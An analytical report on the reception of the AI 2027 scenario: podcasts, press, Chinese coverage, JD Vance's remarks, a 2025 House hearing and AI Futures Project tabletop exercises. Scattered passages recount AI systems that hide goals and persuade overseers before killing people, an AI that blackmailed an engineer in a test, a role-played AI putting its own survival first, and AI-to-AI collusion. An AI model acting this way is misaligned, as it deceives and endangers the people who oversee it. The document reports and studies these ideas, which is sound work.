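Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that their largest interview audience came from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which has many listeners who work on AI or follow it closely. They wrote that 166,000 people had watched Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander within a few weeks, roughly one for every six visitors to the AI 2027 website. Over about three hours, Patel asked the two whether an intelligence explosion was likely and why language models were not yet making scientific discoveries, and later about the race with China and who would control powerful AI.

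Other hosts brought the scenario to audiences with quite different politics. On 15 April, Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security that works with the Brookings Institution. The episode page, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), describes their subject as the "hypothetical evolution" of AI.

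Glenn Beck, a conservative talk-show host, interviewed Kokotajlo about nine days later. *'Permanent dystopia'* (2025), the write-up by Beck's network, Blaze Media, accused companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind of a "reckless race" towards an army of geniuses. Kokotajlo told Beck that the heads of these companies openly intended to build superintelligence. Within two weeks, Kokotajlo had appeared on both Beck's programme and Hard Fork, where his interview followed an attack on Trump's trade policy.

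On 17 May, Daniel Kokotajlo spoke to Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who covers foreign policy, on GZERO World. The main worry in the episode, *OpenAI whistleblower Daniel Kokotajlo on superintelligence and existential risk of AI* (2025), was that AI was developing faster than regulation. None of these hosts published figures for how many people heard the episodes or how many listeners were new to the scenario.

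Nate Silver, the election forecaster, and Maria Konnikova, a writer and professional poker player, discussed AI 2027 on their podcast Risky Business. They mostly summarised it, but they disagreed about whether an AI could manipulate people as well as the scenario requires. Silver, who also plays poker, said that good players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker because everyone knows that the others are out to beat them. In ordinary life, she said, people are easier to fool because they have to stay open to real offers of cooperation. Silver thought that people could often spot a manipulator in ordinary life too, citing Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, as someone who was obviously too slick.

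Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that Newsom seemed to be the leading contender for the next Democratic presidential nomination, so not everyone had seen through him. They added that they had tried not to make the story depend on manipulation and their overall forecast would stand without it. That seems right for the forecast's dates, which depend on the speed of research. The race ending relies more on persuasion, because Agent-5 has to win the trust of the company and the government before it can kill anyone. In the same post, Kokotajlo said the race ending depicts an AI getting its way through politics and persuasion.

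### Ross Douthat's interview

Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, gave the scenario some of its longest coverage outside the technology press. Early in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), on 15 May, Kokotajlo said he was now guessing 2028 rather than 2027, and Douthat congratulated him on the extra year of human civilisation. Douthat also said the report had given him dark thoughts for about two hours, until his children and the news about tariffs and the new pope distracted him.

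Douthat did not dispute the idea of superintelligence, but he doubted that it could change the physical world quickly. He had written about zoning and knew how long it takes to get permission to build in the United States. A superintelligence might design a robot plumber in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to find land for the factory and set up its supply chains, and people would control both. He guessed that going from the design to large numbers of factories would take 5 to 10 years.

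Kokotajlo called this a reasonable view but expected the change to come substantially faster. In AI 2027, governments set up special economic zones with no red tape. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AI advisers promise to transform the economy in one year if he cuts red tape, and in ten if he does not, while China faces the same choice. Kokotajlo thought the president would very likely agree. Their disagreement was therefore about politics, with Douthat extrapolating from how American government normally works and Kokotajlo assuming that fear of China would make it work differently.

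### The worry without the date

In his newsletter the following day, *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat told readers he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska, but gave three reasons to take the forecast seriously. Bold predictions about AI, including Kokotajlo's own from 2021, had recently been more accurate than cautious ones. Slower progress would still bring milder versions of the same troubles, as machines took over people's work or ran out of control. And many of the industry's leaders believed something similar, which mattered even if they were deluded.

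The last point is about what powerful people believe, so a reader could accept it without thinking the forecast at all likely. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, made a similar point in its 17 July podcast episode, *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance* (2025). According to the introduction, listeners did not have to agree with the forecast to see that the industry's incentives were dangerous.

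Kelsey Piper covered the scenario on 23 May 2025 in *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention*, written for Future Perfect, Vox's section on the world's largest problems. She first asked readers to imagine that the progress of the past few years continued for a few more, and then that one company used its AI to improve its AI research and pulled ahead of its competitors. Her account starts by extrapolating from things readers had already seen and introduces the robots and bioweapons later.

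Matteo Wong was more sceptical. His article for The Atlantic, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), appeared on 21 August and covered the whole movement of people who fear that AI will end humanity. He described AI 2027 as "at once fastidious and fan-fictional", combining careful analysis of industry trends with extreme extrapolation. He reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry". Kokotajlo and Lifland told him that they now expected superintelligence to arrive later than they had predicted in April.

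The main critic Wong interviewed was Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and a fellow at Mozilla. She told him that the vision of self-improving models that somehow become conscious did not match how these systems work, and that an AI in a hospital or a school was dangerous because of its shortcomings. Her remark was about the movement in general and only partly applies to AI 2027. The plot requires Agent-4 to have goals and be able to hide them, but not to be conscious. Her claim about the source of the danger challenges the scenario more directly, because accepting it would shift money and attention to other problems.

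Wong concluded that the best reason to listen to the movement was that a tiny number of people were shaping a technology of enormous consequence with very little public input or oversight, a concern that had little to do with its central fear. He suggested that the scenario succeeded because a long report full of data, appendices and footnotes is harder to dismiss than an open letter, though he described these features as ornament. Marcus had also complained about them.

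Luisa Rodriguez recorded another interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 9 September. The episode's introduction calls AI 2027 a "narrative forecast" of a "plausible and rapid path" to superintelligence. This is closer to what the authors meant than "prediction" or "science fiction", and the press took some months to arrive at similar wording.

### Replies, bets and prizes

Kokotajlo and colleagues answered their early critics a few weeks after the launch in a long blog post, which linked to the criticisms and summarised most of them fairly. They conceded some points, agreeing with Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, that progress might slow as AI companies became ordinary corporate suppliers and the public turned against them. But they expected the intelligence explosion to happen out of public view before this took effect. Leicht had anticipated that reply and argued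 that investors would not keep funding the companies without successful products on the market. The team pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, which had never released a product, was worth $30 billion.

Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, had calculated that Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The team replied that the computing power behind the largest AI model was growing about fourfold every year, so the effect would be small. The arithmetic supports them. If the same computing power costs 17% more, a developer has to wait until growth makes up the difference:

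ln(1.17) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 0.11 years, or about six weeks

They allowed for a delay of a few months, and accepted that a full recession might matter more.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, wrote that AI 2027 was a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. The AI 2027 team had estimated that reaching superintelligence would take around a hundred years of research at the ordinary human pace, and had compressed this into about a year. Newman put the necessary speed-up at 250 times. If even 1% of the work continued at its old speed, the whole could never go more than 100 times faster, so a 250-fold speed-up requires that share to be below 0.4%.

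The authors endorsed a reply by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't hold up AI systems that are better than the best human researchers at everything, because no tasks are left that only people can do. He thought Newman should have argued instead that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold them up. But he suspected that much better judgement about which experiments to run would get round most of the shortage.

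Peter Johnson, a commenter on LessWrong and Reddit, found a weakness in one of the team's two forecasts of when AI would match the best programmers. It assumed that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles again and again, and that each doubling takes less time than the last. With invented numbers, suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less. The time for all the doublings together, however many there are, is

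6 months ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The task length therefore becomes infinite within five years, whatever its starting value. Johnson joked that the model would reach AGI even from a sloth with an abacus. The team admitted they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way and needed to make its influence clearer. They defended the idea as a real possibility that fitted recent trends, and said the problem affected their other forecast, which had mattered more to them, much less.

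The authors did not concede to AI Explained on how angry the public would be about AI hackers. AI 2027 predicts that in 2027 only 4% of Americans will name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. The authors thought 4% was already a lot, because climate change had scored 1% the month before.

The team had also asked sceptics to bet against them, and by then had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as the judge. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*. If AI 2027 is as accurate as of April 2028, he pays the team $800, and if it is not, the team pays him $100. The judges will come from a list that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AI systems at the time.

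On those terms, the team gains on average if its chance of winning, p, is more than one in nine:

800p = 100(1 − p), so p = 1/9 ≈ 11%

The post nevertheless called Kokotajlo's odds "criminal" and said they amounted to giving Kulveit money. Its writer either gave the new scenario less than an 11% chance of matching the old one or mixed up the two sides of the bet. The sums are too small to prove much about anyone's confidence, but both bets have deadlines, which have not yet arrived. The team was still looking for other bets, and most of the offers came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028.

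The prizes had mixed results. By the time Kokotajlo appeared on Hard Fork, dozens of people had reported typos and other mistakes, and he had a backlog of small payments to make. The contest for rival scenarios drew only about 15 entries, and he told Sun that most were very low quality. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global government. Another jumps from normal life to an AI takeover with almost nothing in between.

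### Europe

Europeans could see the BBC's video, and European writers such as Azhar, who is based in London, joined the online debate. One reader of the team's roundup asked the authors what AI 2027 meant for Europe, since most of the leading AI models and the computing power behind them were elsewhere.

Industriemagazin, an Austrian trade magazine for manufacturers, published a long article on Kokotajlo after the first wave of coverage, when AI 2027 already included a note about the year in its title. The article, *OpenAI-Aussteiger Kokotajlo*, explains the distinction between the most likely year and the median, which many earlier readers had missed. It presents AI 2027 as a detailed scenario, not a certain prediction, and calls the race ending extreme and speculative. For the opposing view, it turns to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and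 Sayash Kapoor, who expect institutions, laws and slow adoption to hold AI back as they did earlier technologies.

The article focused on whether the EU's AI Act would take effect quickly enough. The magazine concluded that the debate mattered because governments would have to make decisions about transparency and control long before anyone knew whether the forecast was right. Wong had reached a similar conclusion in The Atlantic.

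### China

Chinese writers began discussing the scenario within a day of its release. Researchers searched the main Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for more. They analysed nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025.

| Where it appeared | What it was | Recorded audience | What happened to the US–China plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sina Finance and The Paper (news sites) | News article | Unknown | Left out of the timeline |
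| Zhihu (question-and-answer forum) | Thread with at least 36 answers | 155,480 views | Users argued about it openly |
| Bilibili (video site) | Walkthrough of the scenario | 105 views | Mostly kept |
| Bilibili | 46 minutes of the Patel interview, with subtitles | 844 views | Absent |
| Weibo (social network) | Short, dramatic retelling | Not recorded | Brief mention |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | Long analysis | Not recorded | Discussed, with a nickname for China |
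| Juejin (site for programmers) | Retelling under the label "science fiction" | 24 views | Kept, including Taiwan |
| Tencent News | Light-hearted post | 1 like, 1 comment | Left out, apart from a joke |
| Yumiok (blog) | Short summary | Not recorded | Left out |

The researchers described engagement with all of these items as low, which is fair for most of them but not for the Zhihu thread, whose 155,480 views come close to the 166,000 that the authors reported for Patel's interview. The one full Chinese translation the researchers found, made with Google's Gemini, had 105 views, so the Zhihu users who discussed the story in detail had probably read it in English.

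Several Chinese writers described AI 2027 as a 76-page document, but it has 71 pages. The error appears in the headline of the 4 April news article and again in the Yumiok summary two days later. Independent readers are unlikely to miscount in the same way, so the researchers concluded that some writers had copied from others. The news article also ended with Farhadi's criticism, Roose's doubts and Kokotajlo's earlier 70% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, all of which are in Roose's column. This suggests that part of the first Chinese coverage repeated American coverage.

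Discussion varied between publications and platforms. The news article listed events by date from late 2025 to December 2027 but left out the theft of Agent-2, DeepCent and the race. The Tencent post kept the entry about China waking up to AI in mid-2026, with the comment that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule. On Zhihu, many users complained about anti-China bias, and some suspected that the scenario was meant to influence American policy. Others discussed export controls on chips, whether people could keep control of advanced AI, and whether companies should share their models openly. At least one user took the forecast more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record.

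The fullest treatments appeared where few people would see them or under a harmless label. Liu Wei covered the espionage and the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs, but called China "East Big" and left out the slowdown ending. The Juejin post covered both endings. The Bilibili excerpt from Patel's interview stops before the chapter on the race with China. The researchers suspected an editorial choice, but the uploader may simply have stopped after 45 minutes of a three-hour conversation.

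The AI 2027 website remained open to readers in China without a VPN. This surprised the researchers, because the story includes a coup against the Communist Party and a Chinese AI that betrays it. They thought the most likely explanation was that censors concentrate on material that might bring large numbers of people together, and that writers cut the sensitive parts themselves to protect their accounts. They also suggested watching for a change, since Beijing might start to block foreign forecasts like this one if it came to see AGI as an urgent matter of national security.

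The researchers' sample can't show whether censors deleted franker posts or writers censored themselves. It covers nine items from a few days and includes only posts that were still online, which would look equally cautious in either case.

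## Vice President Vance's reading

JD Vance holds the highest office of anyone known to have read AI 2027. The evidence that he read it is a remark he made to Ross Douthat in May 2025. Vance appeared on Douthat's podcast, Interesting Times, while both men were in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV, the weekend after Douthat published his interview with Kokotajlo. Catholic News Agency (2025) presented the conversation as being about Vance's Catholic faith and how he reconciled it with his hard line on immigration, but the two also talked about AI.

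### What he told Douthat

Vance said he was worried about "this stuff" and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," but had not listened to the podcast. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist, and moved to his last question on the subject.

He asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the computer system that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. He also mentioned the difficulty of an arms race, which Vance had already described.

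Vance said twice that he didn't know. If America paused, he said, China might carry on, and then "we find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for People's Republic of China). He posed this as a question and did not answer it.

The paper was almost certainly AI 2027, though neither man named it in this exchange. Vance's next sentence, about the podcast, makes it clear that "the guy" was one of Douthat's guests. Douthat had just interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario and did not need to ask which paper Vance meant. Kokotajlo had written other things, but Vance was unlikely to have come across them that spring.

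Vance did not say whether he had read the whole scenario or only its summary, who had given it to him, or whether he believed its dates. He mentioned no event from the story and did not say that it had changed his mind about anything. His remark is therefore good evidence that the scenario reached him within about six weeks of publication, but almost no evidence that it influenced him.

There is some reason to believe Vance's account of what he read, since a politician who only wanted to look well informed could have claimed to have heard the podcast too. A year later he was similarly frank about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI. America Magazine (2026) reported that he told NBC News he had read only "bits and pieces" of it and some of the coverage, though he found those parts "very profound".

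Vance also talked to Douthat about the Catholic Church. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026), Devan Patel, a consultant who works with both Washington and the Vatican, recalled Vance's view that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was. The remark was unusual for a vice president, but it probably had little to do with AI 2027. Vance is a Catholic convert and was speaking in Rome on the weekend of a new pope's first major ceremony.

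### How the remark travelled

Most viewers of the 80,000 Hours video will have heard Vance's remark, because it comes right at the start. The presenter says that the world listened to Kokotajlo's forecast, "from politicians in Washington", and the video cuts to Vance saying that he is worried and has read the paper. This editing suggests that the paper caused his worry, which Vance never said. He mentioned the worry before the paper, and he may have been worried for months. The clip also ends before Douthat's question about a pause, so viewers don't hear what Vance thought should follow from his worry.

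Some later accounts added details that Vance had not supplied. The introduction to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted him among more than a million people who read the scenario "in the first few weeks". That figure was for website visitors, who may not all have read the scenario, and Vance did not say when he read it. By August 2026, the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* called it a scenario "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance".

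Axios' *First look*, which covered the launch of AI 2040 in July 2026, stated that Vance had read AI 2027 without mentioning that he was the only source. That is a fair summary for a news story. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article that drew on the Washington Post, reported that Vance had admitted reading AI 2027 and that all of it seriously worried him. Vance had said he was worried about "this stuff", so the article turned a remark about AI in general into a reaction to AI 2027. The word "seriously" may be a result of translation.

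Vance never gave the title, but there is little doubt that he was referring to AI 2027. How reading it affected him is less certain.

### A warning about AI, or about China?

SE Gyges, a critic of the scenario, took Vance's answer as proof that AI 2027 had failed completely if it was meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously. Gyges argued that, whatever its authors intended, people received it as a recommendation and as a cautionary tale about competing with China rather than about building AI carelessly.

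Gyges blamed the scenario's storytelling, arguing that the arms race drives the plot and the thriller material about China crowds out the discussion of safety. In the scenario, Chinese AI always turns out misaligned, while American AI has at least a chance of turning out well, so worrying about safety becomes the same as wanting America to win. A defender of the scenario replied that the developer's nationality doesn't matter. Without American competitors, DeepCent would still try to automate AI research and could still end up with its own Agent-4.

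Another commenter read the Vance interview in the opposite way. Even before AI 2027, American policymakers had spent more than a decade thinking about competition with China, and they usually responded to any new technology by saying that America must beat China to it. The commenter therefore thought it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed a pause at once, and had instead raised a reasonable doubt about whether China would pause too. To the commenter, this suggested that Vance understood the danger of losing control of AI, which would be an immensely good result for any single piece of writing. One reply was that if politicians are asked whether to pause and fall behind China, the pause will lose "100 times out of 100", and that anyone who wanted to make them immune to arguments for regulation would frame the question that way.

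The transcript supports part of each reading. Gyges is right about what Vance's answer leaves out. Douthat had asked about AI getting out of control, and Vance replied with a fear about China controlling AI. In the race ending, the United States stays ahead of China until its own AI kills everyone. A reader persuaded by that ending might have said that winning the race would not help if nobody could control the winning AI, but Vance did not say this.

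The difference between Vance's argument and the scenario's can be put in numbers, though these are invented. Suppose that a pause by both countries is worth 10 to the United States, a pause by the United States alone is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 4 whatever China does. If q is the chance that China would pause too, then pausing is the better choice when

10q + 0 × (1 − q) > 4, which means q > 0.4

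A pause looks better if q is higher, which could be achieved with inspections that would show whether China was keeping its side of a deal. It also looks better if carrying on is worth less than 4, because the AI that wins the race may obey nobody. If carrying on is worth only 1, q only has to be above 0.1, so a pause makes sense even if China will probably cheat. The race ending of AI 2027 is an argument of the second kind, but Vance's answer was only about q.

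Gyges is less convincing in treating the scenario as the source of Vance's concern with China. Vance had described the arms race before Douthat asked about a pause, and his best-known speech on AI, given seven weeks before AI 2027 came out, was about American leadership in the field. The commenter was right that the habit predated the scenario, but gave Vance, and through him the scenario, too much credit, since Douthat brought up the pause. Vance's "I don't know" counts for something because he could have said no, but it is also a convenient answer for a politician who doesn't want to commit himself.

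Vance's answer fits the slowdown ending a little better than the race ending. The committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4 while DeepCent is close behind, which is very like the problem Vance described. He may have recognised the problem from the scenario, but any official who had thought briefly about AI and China could have identified it alone.

The AI Futures Project later addressed his question directly, whether or not it had him in mind. AI 2040 calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, a pause in which each side can check that the other is complying. In the example's terms, the plan aims to raise q. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

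### Vance on AI before and after

Before he read the scenario, Vance had set out his views on AI in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Soliman (2025), in *JD Vance Unveils America’s AI Doctrine*, summarised his message as being that America would lead in AI, resist regulatory overreach and protect free expression. Late in 2026, The New Republic, which ran *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, recalled his warning at the summit that "excessive regulation" could hold back innovation.

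By comparison, his answer to Douthat in May sounds more open to the idea that AI could go badly wrong. The difference may come from the settings rather than from AI 2027, which he had read in between. One was a prepared speech to foreign governments, and the other was a relaxed talk with a fellow Catholic who had asked him about the dangers. Showing that he changed his mind would require a comparable interview from before April 2025.

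Vance's remarks in 2026 show no lasting move towards slowing AI down. In an NBC News interview that May, he returned to the idea of moral leadership. He said that AI raised profound questions about work, war and how people deal with one another, and, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that "the church is the best leader" for thinking them through. He still held the view he had expressed in Rome a year earlier, but it is the one least likely to have come from AI 2027.

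It was also unclear how his views might be put into practice, according to The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), published in June. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, told the magazine he was not surprised that there was no plan for AI's effects on jobs, since no country seemed to have a well-thought-out one.

Vance came closest to answering Douthat's question again in September 2026, when leading AI companies were asking for regulation and he publicly questioned why. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that he called the companies' efforts a "Trojan horse" and told Americans they should not be scared. But *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China.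 He had set the same condition in Rome sixteen months earlier.

The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Douthat had asked whether the government could stop in an emergency, while the companies were asking it to regulate them before one. Vance could be unsure about an emergency stop and still oppose a general slowdown. But if AI 2027 had persuaded him that the race itself was the danger, September 2026 was the obvious time to say so, because he had little to lose by agreeing with the companies.

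Vance's version of a pause left the decision to the companies. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." In Salon, *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) presented this as a half-sceptical act, useful to Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The 2028 presidential election would give Vance a reason to sound worried about AI regardless of what he had read.

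A few weeks later, Vance told NBC News that the alarm over AI reminded him of the panic during the COVID-19 pandemic. He accepted that the risks were real but thought the response might be out of proportion. He argued that developers should bear most of the responsibility and that too much regulation might even shield them from it, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti (*Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026). At about the same time, President Trump approved a legally non-binding agreement under which independent auditors would assess the safety of AI systems. In July, Axios had described the administration as having only just come round to the idea of AI safety. This shift came more than a year after Vance read AI 2027, and nothing on record connects the two.

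Vance's closest match to the scenario so far came in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said superintelligence would be fine as long as people remembered that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". Taken alone, this could pass for a summary of the difference between the two endings of AI 2027.

But Vance cited the first chapter of Genesis as his source, in which God gives human beings dominion over the earth. He asked Congress for laws to protect free speech from censorship by machines. Even his use of the word "superintelligence" had a simpler explanation, since Trump had ordered the executive branch at the end of September to use it in place of "AI", according to *Вице-президент США* (2026), a report on the speech from the Russian technology site CNews.

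CNews also reported Vance's warning that AI might create extreme inequality along with great wealth. He said robots would not take every job, but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. In Rome he had feared that China would use AI to enslave Americans, and in Alabama he thought the danger could come from home. Both times he was worried about some people using AI to dominate others. AI 2027 also describes this danger, since even its happier ending leaves a small group with power over everyone else. But its best-known warning is about an AI that nobody controls, and Vance has not said publicly that he thinks this is likely.

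## Congress, officials and the exercises run for them

About five weeks after Vance spoke to Douthat in Rome, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Members and witnesses talked about superintelligence and about AI systems that build their own successors, which are the main ideas of AI 2027, but none of them mentioned the scenario. Fifteen months later, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, which had turned to the subject because OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's computers. Congressional staff have also played in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, though the project does not name them.

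### The House hearing of June 2025

The hearing, on 25 June 2025, was mostly about how to stay ahead of China. Nobody named AI 2027, Kokotajlo or the AI Futures Project in the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The year 2027 came up only in estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. He thought that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. He also thought the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027.

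Another witness, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, later used Amodei's phrase about geniuses and credited it to Clark. A member who left the hearing believing that something like AGI might arrive in 2027 had just heard that from Anthropic, whose date was, if anything, slightly earlier than the scenario's.

Most of the speakers who worried about losing control of AI also gave a source for the worry:

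| Speaker | Worry | Source they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | A "rogue AI army" that escapes human control | A clip from *The Matrix*, and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | An AI that blackmailed an engineer in a test | Clark's newsletter |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Superintelligence as an existential threat | Beall's testimony |
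| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | AI that does its own research and development | None |
| Mark Beall (witness) | A race to superintelligence that humanity could lose | Warnings from Nobel and Turing Award winners |

Moran's question came closest to the scenario. He said AI systems already, in effect, write their own rules, which programmers used to write, and would soon be able to do their own research. He asked how the United States could make use of this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it very occasionally tries to blackmail people. Beall said automated research was "the very clear red line in which the danger starts". Moran agreed, then said America had to win the race.

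Moran introduced the idea with "it is my understanding" and did not say where he had learned it. AI 2027 is only one possible source, since AI companies discuss automated research openly.

Beall argued that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and the other to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and if dangerous systems seemed close, he wanted a narrow discussion with China about safeguards that each side could verify. These proposals would fit the scenario's slowdown ending. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, also spoke of a race to superintelligence, but he wanted the country to run it with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first to arrive would probably become the superpower of the century. His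 argument is much like the scenario's argument for continuing with Agent-4. Because the scenario contains both positions, a member of Congress could have sounded like it while holding either.

Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its AI and create an independent power that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for the answers in writing. Dunn asked Clark whether he should worry about his own computer turning on him. Clark told him not to, because companies like Anthropic look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

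Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on a different exchange. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark said it hadn't so far, and that safer products sell better, as seat belts and airbags had shown with cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, disagreed and was more afraid that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might happen.

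People who already worried about superintelligence were delighted with the hearing. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, on thezvi, but thought that most of the talk was rhetoric about beating China and that Clark had held back what he knew about the dangers. Krishnamoorthi was drafting an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz agreed that this was common sense, but pointed out that nobody knows how to do it.

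The hearing shows only that some members of Congress had concerns similar to those in AI 2027 less than three months after it appeared.

### How the exercise works

The day after the hearing, Fortune ran an article about an AI Futures Project tabletop exercise. In *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out*, Goldman (2025) interviewed Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI that January and had recently played the exercise with 11 other people for five hours.

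The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy and is running it. Each player takes a part and tries to act as that person or organisation really would. In Adler's game, the parts included the president and his chief of staff, the branches of the American government, the Chinese government and its AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its rivals, the companies' safety teams, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months. The players negotiate and announce what they will do, and a facilitator from the project guides the game. When nobody can say how something would turn out, they roll dice.

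Adler played the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he explained that his first task was to roll for his character's values, because he and the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values they want. The roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Each round, it became more capable and better at training still more powerful AIs. Other characters kept asking it for advice about superintelligence. Later, a second player joined as a rogue AI in Chinese hands.

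Adler told Goldman he was surprised that the biggest struggle might be between AIs rather than between AIs and people. He concluded that people needed to watch the messages that AI agents send one another. He also thought companies should treat their AIs as security teams treat employees who might turn against the company, with controls that would work even if the AI was trying to cause harm.

In the title of his account, Adler directly claims that the exercise influenced him, which is better evidence of influence than anything from the House hearing. But he was already very worried about AI. When he left OpenAI, he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and Kokotajlo was his friend and former colleague. The exercise seems to have changed which dangers he thought about most, but he gave no sign that it changed how likely he thought they were.

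The design of the game makes the second kind of change hard to justify. The AIs improve at the speed that AI 2027 forecasts, whatever the players do or believe. Goldman reminded Adler that critics thought the scenario had underestimated limits such as hardware, energy and regulation. Adler replied that the team's work was the state of the art and that the world should be ready in case it was right. A congressional aide can learn from the exercise how a president might behave if AI moved that fast. But because the game assumes that speed, playing it gives her no evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon.

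In one variant of the exercise, an American government that took the dangers very seriously led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, where the Chinese government was the worried one, the AIs did. The player who described both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. Without a deal, the player argued, the United States would probably win the race, so China would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China has little to offer an American government that isn't afraid. Kokotajlo, who was there, thought China could have played more boldly. The player's explanation is more encouraging than Vance's answer to the question of whether China would pause too, but the players had assumed an unusually competent president.

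### Who has played

The team has run the exercise more than 30 times, according to AI 2027. At a dozen players each, that would be about 360 places, though some people may have played more than once. The exercises have reached far fewer people than the videos, but the players took part for hours at a time, and some of them work for legislators.

The project lists its players by profession, not name, so it is impossible to tell how many congressional staff took part, whom they worked for, or whether any elected politician joined them. The player who described the two variants could not identify the others or reveal his or her own role. A rule like this lets officials speak freely, but it also means an exercise could influence a government without leaving public evidence.

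Organisations other than the AI Futures Project run similar games, so an official who mentions having "war-gamed" advanced AI may be referring to one of those. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reported that members and staff of two House committees, including the China committee, worked through a crisis over Taiwan in July 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, hosted the game. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes ten exercises about AI and biological weapons, with 119 participants who included senior government officials.

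Outside government, people have made their own versions of the exercise. Ω Labs, a community space, advertised an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* with a facilitator who plays "Reality", and recommended the AI 2027 website as background reading. Contrary Research wrote a diceless game for a retreat, set in a world inspired by the scenario. The rules describe the theft of the AI weights, the arrival of AGI and the intelligence explosion, all in 2027, as "the trajectory the world is on", a more confident claim than AI 2027 makes.

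### Powerful people as a third priority

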